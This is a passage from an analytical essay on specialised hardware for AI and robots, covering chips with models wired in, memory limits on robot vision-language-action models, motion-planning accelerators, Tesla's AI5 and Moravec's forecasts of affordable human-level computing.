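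The first product took much longer. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024 and was about 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. Much of that time went into designing the part of the chip that all later models would share, so the first product is not a fair test of the two-month claim. The next models should have been a better test. Bajic expected to have a mid-sized reasoning model running on the HC1 platform in the company's laboratories by spring 2026, and planned to deploy a leading model on HC2 chips in winter.

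AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, bought Taalas before HC2 was due in service. AMD (2026) announced the agreement on 6 August and said it would combine the technology with its own Instinct GPUs. It completed the purchase on 17 November. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, a Korean news report, gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which AMD will pay up to $1.4 billion only if certain conditions are met. Three days later, LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) still named only the HC1 and said nobody outside AMD knew how AMD would fit the technology into its product range. The purchase shows that a large chipmaker takes wired-in models seriously, but Taalas has not yet shown publicly that it can deliver a new one in two months.

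### How long a wired-in model has to last

A cheap chip with a model wired into it can pay for itself even if the model is soon replaced. Suppose a company's GPUs last four years and it changes its model every six months. It then needs eight sets of wired-in chips over the life of one set of GPUs. Taalas claims that its hardware costs a twentieth as much to build. At that ratio, all eight sets would cost 40% as much as the GPUs. If each set actually costs a fifth as much, they would cost 160% as much. The company breaks even if each set costs an eighth as much as the GPUs, or a quarter as much if it keeps each model for a year.

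This leaves out savings on electricity, which favour the wired-in chip, and the two months of manufacture, during which the company has to run each new model on something else. *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a plan attributed to AMD for covering that gap, in which customers would test a model on GPUs first and move it to wired-in chips once they were satisfied. They would still need GPUs for every new model, but could reuse the GPUs for the next one after a few months.

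The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is growing, and that users become attached to a model and complain when a company withdraws it, both of which would give models longer lives. Qwen's quick succession of versions is evidence against the first claim. There is better evidence that old models stay in use. Cerebras was still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B in February 2026, at 10 cents per million tokens, although much stronger models had appeared. A business that has tested a model on a routine job, such as sorting customer emails, may have little reason to change it.

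Fixed hardware suits leading models much less well. Companies pay for these models because they are better than last year's, so a chip that can't be updated loses value quickly. Leading models are also very large. HC2 is meant to hold 20 billion weights per chip, so one copy of a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. The Kaitchup reports 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 spread over many such chips, but this figure comes from a simulation. If a laboratory finds a serious fault in its model after the chips are made, adapters and filters may not correct it, and the laboratory would then have to replace all the chips.

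### Stable jobs in small devices

Wired-in models might suit small devices better, since these often do one job for years. In *AI baked into silicon*, falkai suggests smart glasses and other wearables, which would have longer battery life, answer faster and work without a network. But the buyer would have to keep the same model for the life of the device.

Memory is a serious problem for AI on devices such as phones. Bhoot's *Compressing an 11B VLM to 2.7-bit weights for Arm mobile CPUs* describes an 11-billion-weight model that interprets pictures and text. It needs 21.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and more than 5 gigabytes at four bits, which is a large share of a phone's memory. A model wired into the chip would leave that memory free.

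The HC1, at 815 square millimetres, is much too big for a phone. At the same density, a phone-sized chip of 100 square millimetres would hold roughly a billion weights, or 2.5 billion if HC2 reaches its target on a chip the size of the HC1. The energy use is more promising. The HC1's card uses about 200 watts to produce 17,000 tokens per second, or about 0.012 joules per token. At that rate, a device that wrote 20 tokens per second would need about a quarter of a watt to generate them, plus whatever the chip leaks while idle. CNX Software noted the appeal for robots that hold conversations, but also that Taalas had designed the HC1 for 2.5-kilowatt servers.

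Cheap programmable chips already handle many of the most stable tasks. heise online lists speech recognition, spotting objects in surveillance video and detecting faults in machines from their sound. Device makers run these on neural processing units, small accelerators that many companies sell and that can load improved models as they become available. A chip with the model wired in would have to be enough cheaper or more efficient to make up for losing those updates. Taalas aimed its first product at data centres instead.

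## What the computer inside a robot has to do

A humanoid robot has more room for chips than a phone, but it also runs on a battery. Nvidia's GB300, a data-centre GPU, has a rated power of 1,400 watts. It would empty a two-kilowatt-hour battery in under an hour and a half, even if the robot's motors used no power. A 130-watt computer would take about 15 hours. A bigger battery adds weight that the motors have to move, and the chip's heat has to leave through the robot's body.

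Computers that draw less power are usually slower. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the minimum time two Nvidia products would need to make one decision with the same model. The RTX 5090, a desktop GPU rated at 575 watts, needs at least 108 milliseconds. The Jetson AGX Thor, a 130-watt module for robots, needs at least 340. At full rated power, the GPU would use 62 joules per decision and the module 44, so the module draws less power mainly because it works more slowly. Its low-power memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,792 for the desktop GPU.

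A data-centre GPU can use each reading of the weights for many users at once, but a robot's computer serves only one robot, so it loses this advantage. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that Thor, running a model called π0.5, took 127 milliseconds to compute one set of movements and 267 milliseconds to compute 20 sets together.

### Layers that run at different speeds

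Engineers reduce the computer's load by splitting a robot's software into layers. Helix 02, which the American humanoid robot maker Figure introduced in January 2026, has three layers. The rates for the two faster layers come from eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, and the planner's rate comes from Figure's *Helix*, which describes the 2025 version.

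| Layer | What it does | Times per second | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2, the planner | Interprets the scene and an instruction such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it" | 7 to 9 | 110 to 140 milliseconds |
| System 1, the movement model | Turns the goal, camera images and touch signals into movements of the whole body | 200 | 5 milliseconds |
| System 0, the body controller | Keeps the robot balanced and controls the force of each contact | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |

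The fastest layer, the body controller System 0, is a neural network with only 10 million weights, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. At one byte per weight, running it 1,000 times a second requires reading 10 gigabytes per second, while running a planner with 3 billion weights eight times a second requires 24 gigabytes per second. System 0 has the strictest deadline, but its weights could stay in a processor's fast on-chip memory, while the planner's have to be read from main memory on every run.

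Many other robots use a single vision-language-action model for both planning and movement. The model usually produces a chunk of movements at once, and a simpler controller carries them out. At 20 movements per second, a chunk of 50 lasts two and a half seconds, so even a slow model can keep the robot moving. But if the robot carries out the whole chunk, the last movements are based on an image more than two seconds old.

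Layers can also share one chip if the urgent work goes first. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a drone with a Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor. The chip takes 51 milliseconds to produce a steering command, which is a single token, and about 160 to describe the surroundings in two or three sentences. Steering 20 times a second would keep the chip fully busy, so the drone gives steering priority and describes the scene less often, in the background.

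### How memory limits the reaction rate

As with language models, the time a chip needs to read the weights limits how often a robot's model can run. A model with 3 billion weights at one byte each fills 3 gigabytes. With Thor's memory, the limit is

273 gigabytes per second / 3 gigabytes = 91 passes per second

or 11 milliseconds per pass. Real robots are much slower, partly because one decision often takes more than one pass.

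The model π0, for example, has 2.7 billion weights. About 300 million of them belong to a part that starts with random movements and improves them in ten steps, so the chip reads those weights ten times. The chip therefore reads 2.4 billion + 10 × 0.3 billion = 5.4 billion weights per decision, twice the size of the model. At one byte per weight, this lowers the limit from 101 decisions per second to 51. At the more usual two bytes, the limit is 25. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) also count the other data that the chip has to move, and calculate a limit of 19 decisions per second.

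Models that output movements as text are slower still, because each token takes a full pass through the model. VLA-0 has 3.75 billion two-byte weights and needs 208 tokens per decision. Reading 7.5 gigabytes 208 times takes Thor at least 5.7 seconds. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 6.3 seconds, so the estimate is close once it includes the number of passes.

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open models on Thor, one of them in two versions. The fastest took 77 milliseconds. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variation in speed, but the number of repeated steps had a large effect. The simulated robot carried out a movement every 50 milliseconds, and only 10 of the 19 versions produced movements fast enough to keep up.

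The memory estimate also leaves out the work done before the model starts. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion weights, which Thor could read in under 12 milliseconds at one byte each. With the best software available, a decision took 46 milliseconds. Preparing the camera images and the instruction took 39% of that time, and a faster accelerator would not shorten this step because it runs on the CPU. A third of the preparation time was spent waking idle CPU cores.

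Arithmetic speed, which chip makers advertise, matters less. When π0.5 or GR00T improves its movements step by step, it does 20 to 150 operations per byte it reads. Thor would need about 3,800 operations per byte to reach its top speed with 4-bit numbers, so most of its arithmetic units are idle during these steps. Nvidia (2025) advertised Thor as having 7.5 times the AI computing power of Orin. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* reports that π0.5 ran only 2.4 times as fast on Thor as on Orin.

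Better software increased speed more than the new chip did. Xu and colleagues cut π0.5's time on the same Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds by combining many small operations into fewer large ones and storing weights in fewer bits. The most effective software supported only 2 of the 18 models and ran only on Nvidia's module. An AMD processor with almost the same memory speed took 2.0 to 2.5 times as long as Thor before this work and 5.7 to 7.8 times as long after it, although Thor's faster arithmetic also contributed to the gap.

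### A chip for planning movements

Before learned models became common, researchers had designed special circuits for two calculations that robots do between seeing and moving. One is motion planning, finding a way for an arm to reach its goal without hitting anything. A common method is to choose many poses of the arm and link nearby ones by simple movements to form a road map. The planner then checks every link for collisions and looks for a path along the links that have none. The collision checks can take 99% of the planning time.

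Murray, Floyd-Jones and colleagues, in *Robot Motion Planning on a Chip* (2016), moved most of this work to the design stage:

1. They built a road map for one arm, with no obstacles except permanent ones such as the table.
2. They divided the space around the arm into small blocks and calculated which blocks the arm passes through on each link.
3. They turned each link's list of blocks into a circuit on a reprogrammable chip.
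4. In use, the robot sends the position of every occupied block to all the circuits at once. Each circuit records whether its link is blocked.
5. The robot removes the blocked links and searches for the shortest remaining path.

Adding links to the map makes the chip larger but doesn't slow down the collision checks. The team compared the chip with two standard planning programs running on a four-core, 3.5-gigahertz Intel Xeon processor. The times are in milliseconds.

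| Task | Chip | Road-map program | Tree-search program | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks from a cluttered table to a bin | 0.62 | 815 | 756 | About 1,200 to 1,300 |
| Reaching past three vertical obstacles | 0.63 | 2,738 | 1,074 | About 1,700 to 4,400 |

The collision checks took 0.016 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time went to communication and searching for a path. In a companion paper, *The Microarchitecture of a Real-Time Robot Motion Planning Accelerator*, Murray and colleagues report that the checks drew less than 15 watts. The best GPU planners of the time needed hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of watts.

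These speed-ups somewhat overstate the chip's advantage, because it used a map prepared in advance for the task. The times also exclude converting camera images into occupied blocks. The cameras delivered one picture every 33 milliseconds, so a robot could rarely use a new plan every 0.6 milliseconds. A program that tests many possible plans before choosing one would benefit more from the speed.

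The design was also narrow. The chip had room for about 2,500 links, and the team used 1,024 for the table task. If the arm got bent or picked up an object much larger than its gripper, the map became unreliable, and loading a different one took a few seconds. By 2019 the group had moved to a design that suited many robots (Murray, Floyd-Jones and colleagues, 2019, *A programmable architecture for robot motion planning acceleration*). Murray's thesis, *Accelerated Motion Planning Through Hardware/Software Co-Design* (2019), reports planning times below three microseconds.

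The chip does not seem to have been widely used. It had few obvious buyers at first, because industrial robots mostly repeated fixed movements. Dinesh Manocha, who worked on GPU planners, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Motion-Planning Chip Speeds Robots* that these robots did not use motion planners at all.

Then ordinary processors caught up. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (2023) notes that many roboticists believed the basic steps of planning could not run much faster without special hardware. Its method uses parallel instructions like Intel's MMX, a kind that CPUs had included for many years. Each batch of instructions tests several points spread along a movement, so the program finds most collisions early and can stop checking that movement. According to *Think Fast and Far* (2026), planners of this type and newer GPU planners take between tens of microseconds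 and tens of milliseconds. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026) extends the CPU method to several robots and notes that it avoids the delay of sending data to a separate accelerator.

A robot no longer needs a special chip to produce a plan within a millisecond, mainly because programmers found a better way to use circuits that every robot's computer already had. This resembles what happened to the vision computers that Moravec's colleagues abandoned, but faster CPUs explain little of the change here. At 22% a year, CPUs become only four times as fast in seven years, and the special chip had a thousandfold lead. The tests used different arms and obstacles, so they don't show which approach is faster today.

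### Circuits that match a robot's joints

Special hardware also suits a calculation that robots use to work out how hard to drive their motors. In model predictive control, the robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the beginning and then plans again. To improve each plan, it has to calculate how a small change in the position or speed of any joint would affect the acceleration of all the others. This calculation, called the dynamics gradient, takes 30% to 90% of the running time.

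In *Robomorphic Computing* (2021), Neuman, Plancher and colleagues derived a circuit from the structure of a robot's body. An engineer designs a template once, with a group of circuits for each limb and a unit for each rigid part of the limb. For each robot, the engineer then fills in the number of limbs and parts, their weights and the types of joint.

The joints determine which arithmetic the circuit can leave out. A hinge turns about only one axis, so many of the numbers that describe its motion are always zero. For the first joint of the LBR iiwa, an industrial arm made by Kuka, only 13 of the 36 numbers in one matrix can be nonzero. A circuit designed for that joint needs 64% fewer multipliers and 77% fewer adders. The team's chip had no room for a separate circuit for each of the arm's seven joints, so the team used one shared circuit and got about a third of the possible saving.

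On a reprogrammable chip, a single calculation ran 8 times as fast as on an Intel i7-7700 CPU and 86 times as fast as on an Nvidia RTX 2080 GPU. The GPU was slow because the calculation consists of small steps that depend on each other. A real controller has to run 10 to 128 such calculations per plan and send the data to the chip and back. Under those conditions, the chip was 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast as the CPU and 1.9 to 5.5 times as fast as the GPU.

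By Amdahl's law, making 30% to 90% of the work 2.9 times as fast makes the whole controller 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. Neuman and colleagues estimate that an arm replanning 250 times a second could then look about 100 to 115 steps ahead instead of 80. That would help it recover from disturbances, but the CPU could already control the arm.

Lower power use might be the better reason to build such a chip. The researchers calculated that a version with fixed circuits would use about 1.1 watts, compared with 9.6 for the reprogrammable chip, and run 7.2 times as fast. They did not manufacture it. TNW (2021) reported that the researchers hoped to make a custom chip for every robot and to automate the design. Neuman now continues this research at Boston University's Robomorphic Computing Laboratory, but the method does not seem to have reached commercial robots.

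A separate chip for each type of robot would sell in small numbers. By the earlier break-even calculation, a twofold speed-up would justify a new chip only if about 194,000 were made, assuming five years of use and CPUs that improve by only 8% a year. Automated design would lower the engineering cost but not the cost of preparing a factory to make each version.

Some robot makers have also replaced hand-written control code with trained neural networks. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the System 0 network replaced 109,504 lines of code for balance and coordination. Figure trained it in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, which means that much of the computation happens before the robot is switched on. The finished network needs multiplication and addition, which any AI chip can do. However, Figure published no error rates for its kitchen demonstration,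 and a controller based on equations is easier to check.

### Nvidia's Jetson Thor modules

In 2026 many robot makers buy the same computer, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia shrinks Blackwell for mass robotics* lists 1X, Boston Dynamics, Amazon Robotics and Fanuc among the companies that build on it. The module combines a CPU with a GPU from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia also sells to data centres. Robot makers therefore get a chip whose development other customers largely paid for, as AI researchers did when they first bought graphics cards.

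The top module, the T5000, has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses between 40 and 130 watts. Nvidia rates it at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but according to *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders*, this figure applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. The rate is half that when the chip doesn't skip any. The developer kit with this module went on sale in August 2025 for $3,499.

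Nvidia plans to add two smaller modules, the T3000 and T2000, in the first quarter of 2027. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA launches Jetson Thor T3000 and T2000 for humanoid robots* gives the T3000's speed as up to 865 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 70 watts. If Nvidia counts operations the same way for both modules, the T3000 does about a fifth less arithmetic per watt than the T5000. But it uses less power in total, which makes it easier to cool, and it costs less. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* reports, however, that component costs have risen sharply.

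Robot makers can start programming before the new modules are available. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Jetson Thor computers for mainstream robotics and edge AI* reports that the existing kit can imitate the T3000's performance, and that all Thor modules run the same software. A robot maker with its own chip would have to provide such tools itself.

### Tesla's AI5

Tesla designs chips for its cars and for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Its cars currently use a chip called AI4. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says the next chip, AI5, has about ten times as much raw computing power (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*, 2026). By early December 2026, Tesla had finished designing AI5 but had not yet put it into its robots.

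| Step | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI5 design goes to the factory (tape-out) | April 2026 | Done |
| AI5 goes into Optimus | About April 2027 | Planned |
| Volume production of AI5 starts | 2027 | Possible, according to press reports |
| Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies | About the end of 2027 | Planned |

*Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tape-out date, and *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026, in Hungarian) gives the production date. Musk gave the two Optimus dates on an October investor call, which TMTPost's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* summarises in Chinese. If Tesla keeps to its plan, AI5 will take 12 months from tape-out to first use. OpenAI planned on 13 months for its inference chip, Jalapeño.

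Tesla has changed other parts of the plan. In early October HardverFokusz.hu described AI5 as a chip for both cars and robots. On 22 November Musk said that the cars would stay with AI4 and that AI5 would go first to Optimus and Tesla's training computers. He also said that AI5 and its successor, AI6, would have less memory than planned. HardverFokusz.hu gives the new amounts as 72 gigabytes for AI5 and 144 for AI6, although Faisal, writing later, still gave about 96 for AI5.

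In August, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported Musk's claim that AI5 could do two to three times as much work per watt as Nvidia's products, perhaps at a tenth of the cost. Outsiders cannot test this until they have the chip. Even if AI5 can do arithmetic ten times as fast as AI4, it will not run robot models ten times as fast unless its memory is also ten times as fast. AI5 uses the same general type of low-power memory as Thor.

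Whether AI5 saves Tesla money depends on how many robots it builds. Suppose the chip cost $725 million to develop, which is the consultancy IBS's estimate for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip. If each AI5 replaced a $3,499 Thor kit and cost a tenth as much, Tesla would save about $3,150 per robot and recover the development cost after 230,000 robots. The real saving would be smaller, because the kit contains more than a chip. Making chips for training computers as well would help to spread the development cost.

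According to TMTPost, most of a production line for a million robots a year is in place at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. But Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate, and that parts of the robot's design were still changing. At a million robots a year, developing the chip costs $725 per robot in the first year. A company that builds 5,000 robots would pay $145,000 per robot, so most robot makers have to buy a chip that someone else developed.

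### Running the slow layers off the robot

A robot can also send its camera images to a larger computer, which sends back movement commands. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0 on Thor and on Nvidia's B100, a data-centre GPU. The last column shows how far a hand moving at one metre per second would travel in that time.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
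| Thor, on the robot | None | 53 milliseconds | 5 cm |
| B100 nearby | WiFi 7 | 8 milliseconds | 1 cm |
| B100 nearby | 5G mobile network | 28 milliseconds | 3 cm |
| B100 nearby | 4G mobile network | 73 milliseconds | 7 cm |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G and a slow internet link | 273 milliseconds | 27 cm |

With a good connection, the distant computer returns results sooner than the one on the robot. Even a desktop GPU, the RTX 4090, is faster over WiFi than Thor is on the robot. These are calculated best cases. When other researchers ran π0 on a 4090 with carefully written software, it reached 73% to 83% of the speed the method predicts.

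A robot can send new images before the reply to the previous one arrives. Over 4G and a slow internet link, this raises the number of replies from about 4 to 50 per second. But each reply is still based on an image taken 273 milliseconds earlier, which is a problem if an object or a person has moved since.

Splitting one model between the robot and a server works less well. If the server interprets the scene and the robot calculates the movements, the robot has to download the data that the server's part of the model has stored about the scene. That takes 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 over 5G, so running everything on Thor would usually be faster. A separate planner avoids this download because it sends only a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup".

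Jiang and colleagues assume a constant delay for each network, whereas real wireless connections slow down and drop out. A robot that loses its connection can only carry out the rest of its last chunk of movements. A wheeled robot can then stop, but a humanoid must keep its balance. The body controller has to stay on the robot because it must respond within a millisecond, and WiFi 7 alone adds about 2.5 milliseconds in each direction. Xu and colleagues mention privacy as another reason to avoid servers, since the images may show the inside of a home.

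### When the chip decides whether a robot works

A fixed arm in a factory can use mains electricity and a cable to a server, so its owner can buy whatever computer is cheapest. The only benefit of a specialised chip for such an arm is lower cost. The same is true for motion planning, which now runs fast enough on a CPU.

The choice of processor matters more for a robot that has to run a large model without a reliable connection. A CPU alone would be too slow. To interpret three camera images and an instruction, π0 passes about 800 tokens through 2 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, this takes 3.2 trillion operations. A CPU that sustained one trillion per second would need over three seconds. Thor could do the arithmetic in about 12 milliseconds at its top 16-bit speed, although its memory makes the actual time longer. Such a robot needs a parallel processor, but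 an ordinary GPU design is enough.

Larger models are where a better robot chip could make a real difference. Jiang and colleagues consider ten decisions per second acceptable and calculated the rate for enlarged versions of π0 with 16-bit weights:

| Number of weights | Thor | B100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19 per second | 314 per second |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 per second | 74 per second |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 per second | 40 per second |
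| 81.3 billion | Does not fit in memory | 10 per second |

Reducing the weights to four bits would make Thor at most about four times faster where memory is the limit. The 9-billion-weight model could then reach 16 decisions per second, but the 17-billion-weight model would stay below nine. To run the larger model faster on the robot, engineers would need faster memory within the same power budget, a model that repeats fewer steps, or a chip with the weights built in, which the owner could not update.

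Whether larger models are worth using depends on the task and on whether there is enough robot data to train them. A lunar rover that approaches its dock slowly can manage with three decisions per second, but a glass that slips from a robot's hand falls 57 centimetres in the 340 milliseconds Thor takes to make one decision.

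## How specialised hardware changes forecasts of cheap capable machines

Moravec forecast when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain. A specialised chip changes that date, and a short formula gives the size of the change.

### A formula for the change in date

Suppose that general-purpose chips do e^(rt) times as much work per dollar after t years as they do today. Here r = ln(1 + λ), and λ is the yearly improvement. If a capable machine needs K times as much work per dollar as today's chips offer, it becomes affordable in ln K / r years. A specialised chip that does S times as much work per dollar as a general-purpose chip of the same date reduces the requirement to K/S, so the machine becomes affordable earlier by

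ln K / r − ln(K/S) / r = ln S / r years

The brain's computing power, K, cancels out of the calculation, so people who disagree about it by a factor of 10,000 can still agree on how many years a given chip would save.

Rival chips keep improving during the design. If it takes D years, a planned gain of S brings the date forward by only

ln S / r − D years

Moravec thought that a specialised machine typically took five years to develop. If the planned gain is tenfold and the cost of computing halves every year, r is 0.693 and general-purpose machines achieve the same gain in ln 10 / r = 3.3 years. The specialised machine therefore arrives 1.7 years after an equally good general-purpose one. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and for the 29 months that OpenAI planned between first hiring engineers for its Jalapeño chip and first using it.

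| Yearly improvement of general-purpose chips | Tenfold gain, 5 years | Tenfold gain, 29 months | Twofold gain, 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (cost halves yearly) | 1.7 years lost | 0.9 years gained | 1.4 years lost |
| 48% | 0.9 years gained | 3.5 years gained | 0.6 years lost |
| 22% | 6.6 years gained | 9.2 years gained | 1.1 years gained |
| 8% | 25 years gained | 27 years gained | 6.6 years gained |

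When a specialised design in the table loses to a general-purpose chip, the loss doesn't delay cheap machines, because buyers can use the chip that reached the same performance first. The design team loses the time and money it spent, as Moravec's colleagues did with their vision computers.

The rate at which general-purpose chips improve matters more than the size of the speed-up. Raising the planned speed-up from 10 to 20 times adds 1.8 years at a 48% rate, while lowering the rate from 48% to 8% adds 24 years. But the 25-year gain assumes that general-purpose chips will improve by only 8% a year for the next three decades and that buyers have no other choice. AI developers can buy GPUs, whose performance per dollar has recently risen by about 49% a year, so the 48% row applies to most AI work.

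### What the formula assumes

Most importantly, the formula assumes that hardware is the bottleneck. If chips for a household robot were expected to be cheap enough in 2032, but enough training data was not expected until 2035, a chip that brought the first date forward to 2027 would still not make the robot possible before 2035.

Supercomputers give a partial test. Moravec expected them to pass 100 million MIPS within about a decade of 1998, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner did ten times that many arithmetic operations per second, but no human-level AI followed. The test is only partial because the laboratories that owned such machines used them for physics, as Moravec had also expected, so nobody found out what AI researchers could have done with them.

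S must also measure work per dollar. A chip that is ten times as fast and ten times as expensive has an S of 1. The cost includes any profit the seller makes. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar that Google spent on its TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's newer GB300. At 49% a year, that difference equals 2.3 years of improvement. An outside customer would gain less, because they would also pay Google's profit margin.

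S must also be the gain for the whole program, which by Amdahl's law can be far smaller than the gain for the part that the chip speeds up. The formula is correct only if the gain is permanent, which requires the specialised chip's successors to improve as quickly as its rivals.

### Moravec's model of researchers and computers

Moravec made a similar calculation in 1998, when Hanson asked whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got all the computers. In Moravec's model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The last column, which is not in his model, shows the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

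| Researchers | Computing power for each (workstation = 1) | Year of human-level AI | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

The date-shift formula gives the same results. An eightfold increase in computing power saves ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 years, which brings year 20 forward to year 17. The researchers buy bigger versions of existing machines, so there is no design delay to subtract. A hundredfold increase saves 6.6 years, which Moravec rounded down to six.

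He slightly underestimated how much smaller teams could spend on computing, because dismissing a researcher also frees a salary. A budget of $200 million a year gives each of 125 researchers $1.5 million for computing after salaries. That is 15 times the cost of a workstation rather than 8, which brings the date forward to year 16.

Moravec still preferred many researchers with cheap machines, because the model leaves out the work of discovery. He thought engineers were retracing the evolution of intelligence, mostly by trial and error, and that many advances required luck, which "depends on having enough lottery tickets". To make the same discoveries in 140 researcher-years instead of 20,000, each member of the team of ten would have to be about 140 times as productive, and he did not believe that even the best ten people could do it. They would also have to work on rare supercomputers with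 poor software, and their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, so most people would have to wait several more years for it.

Moravec also had a political objection. Giving all the field's equipment to 1% of its laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but he guessed that the outcry would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, those laboratories would still have ten times their old computing power, which would put them 3.3 years ahead.

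Hanson wanted a proper production function, an equation that gives the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. With that and an estimate of the trials needed, one could calculate the best plan. He noted that, oddly, if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec expected commercial competition to find the right balance between "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

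A specialised chip avoids part of this trade-off, because every researcher gets more computing power and nobody has to be dismissed. If an eightfold gain were available off the shelf, all 1,000 researchers would reach the threshold in year 17. But if the chip speeds up only one family of methods, researchers can run more trials only within that family, which is Hooker's worry about fixed hardware.

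### Whether $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS

Moravec forecast in 1998 that machines with 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so a fair test is what $2,000 buys today.

The table compares a desktop CPU, a gaming GPU and a robot computer. The speeds are theoretical peaks calculated from the makers' specifications, in trillions of operations per second. The 4-bit figures leave out Nvidia's doubling for "sparse" calculations.

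| Machine | Price | 32-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Share of Moravec's figure per $2,000, 32-bit | The same, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, a 16-core CPU | $649 (2024 launch) | 5 | No 4-bit circuits | 16% | – |
| Nvidia RTX 5080, a gaming GPU | $2,000 (October 2026) | 56 | 900 | 56% | 900% |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor developer kit | $3,499 (2025 launch) | 8 | 1,035 | 5% | 590% |

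The GPU's price comes from *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) and is twice the list price of $999. The CPU and GPU also need the other parts of a PC to work.

If each 4-bit operation counts as an instruction, both the gaming GPU and the robot computer exceed the forecast several times over. If only 32-bit operations count, none of the three reaches it. The CPU reaches even 16% only if every number in a parallel instruction is counted separately. If each of its 16 cores instead completes three ordinary instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, the CPU runs at 240,000 MIPS, or 0.7% of Moravec's figure for $2,000. At 22% growth a year, CPUs would need another 25 years to reach that figure.

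The stricter count better matches Moravec's unit. He took his MIPS ratings from standard test programs that exercise memory as well as arithmetic, and he described the ratings as representative of what most programs achieve. An instruction can also compare two values or jump to another part of the program, whereas a 4-bit circuit in a GPU only multiplies and adds, and often waits for data.

But he derived the 100 million MIPS from edge detection in the retina, a task that can be done nearly as well with low-precision numbers as with high-precision ones. A camera typically records each point of an image in 8 bits, and an edge detector multiplies neighbouring points by small weights and adds them up, which GPUs do very well.

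One compromise is to weight each operation by its number of bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares AI chips. Eight 4-bit operations then count as one 32-bit operation. By that measure, $2,000 buys 113% of Moravec's figure with the gaming GPU and 74% with the robot kit. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which keeps old and new chips comparable but leaves out most of what designers have added recently.

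Grace (2015) checked the forecast in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, written for the research project AI Impacts. Grace used a formula in which a machine's speed in millions of FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with fractions) is about 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. This converts 100 million MIPS to 30 trillion FLOPS, which cost about $3 an hour in 2015. By that conversion, Moravec's date was not too late, since Nvidia's RTX 3080 offered 30 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2020 at a list price of $699. However, the formula is less reliable at such speeds because it was fitted to much slower machines.

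Moravec's forecast of speed was good on balance, since cheap hardware reached roughly the predicted level in the predicted decade. But that hardware was the GPU, which got there through parallel circuits and low-precision numbers. The general-purpose processors he had in mind are still far behind.

His forecast of memory has been much less accurate. Moravec noticed that computers usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its cells) hold about a byte each. Both arguments gave 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less, and the Thor kit has 128 gigabytes, about 800 times less. The requirement may have been too high, since a language model with a trillion weights fills only one terabyte at a byte per weight, and such models do a great deal of skilled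 mental work. But even one terabyte, a hundredth of Moravec's figure, is far more than either machine has.

### How Moravec's dates changed

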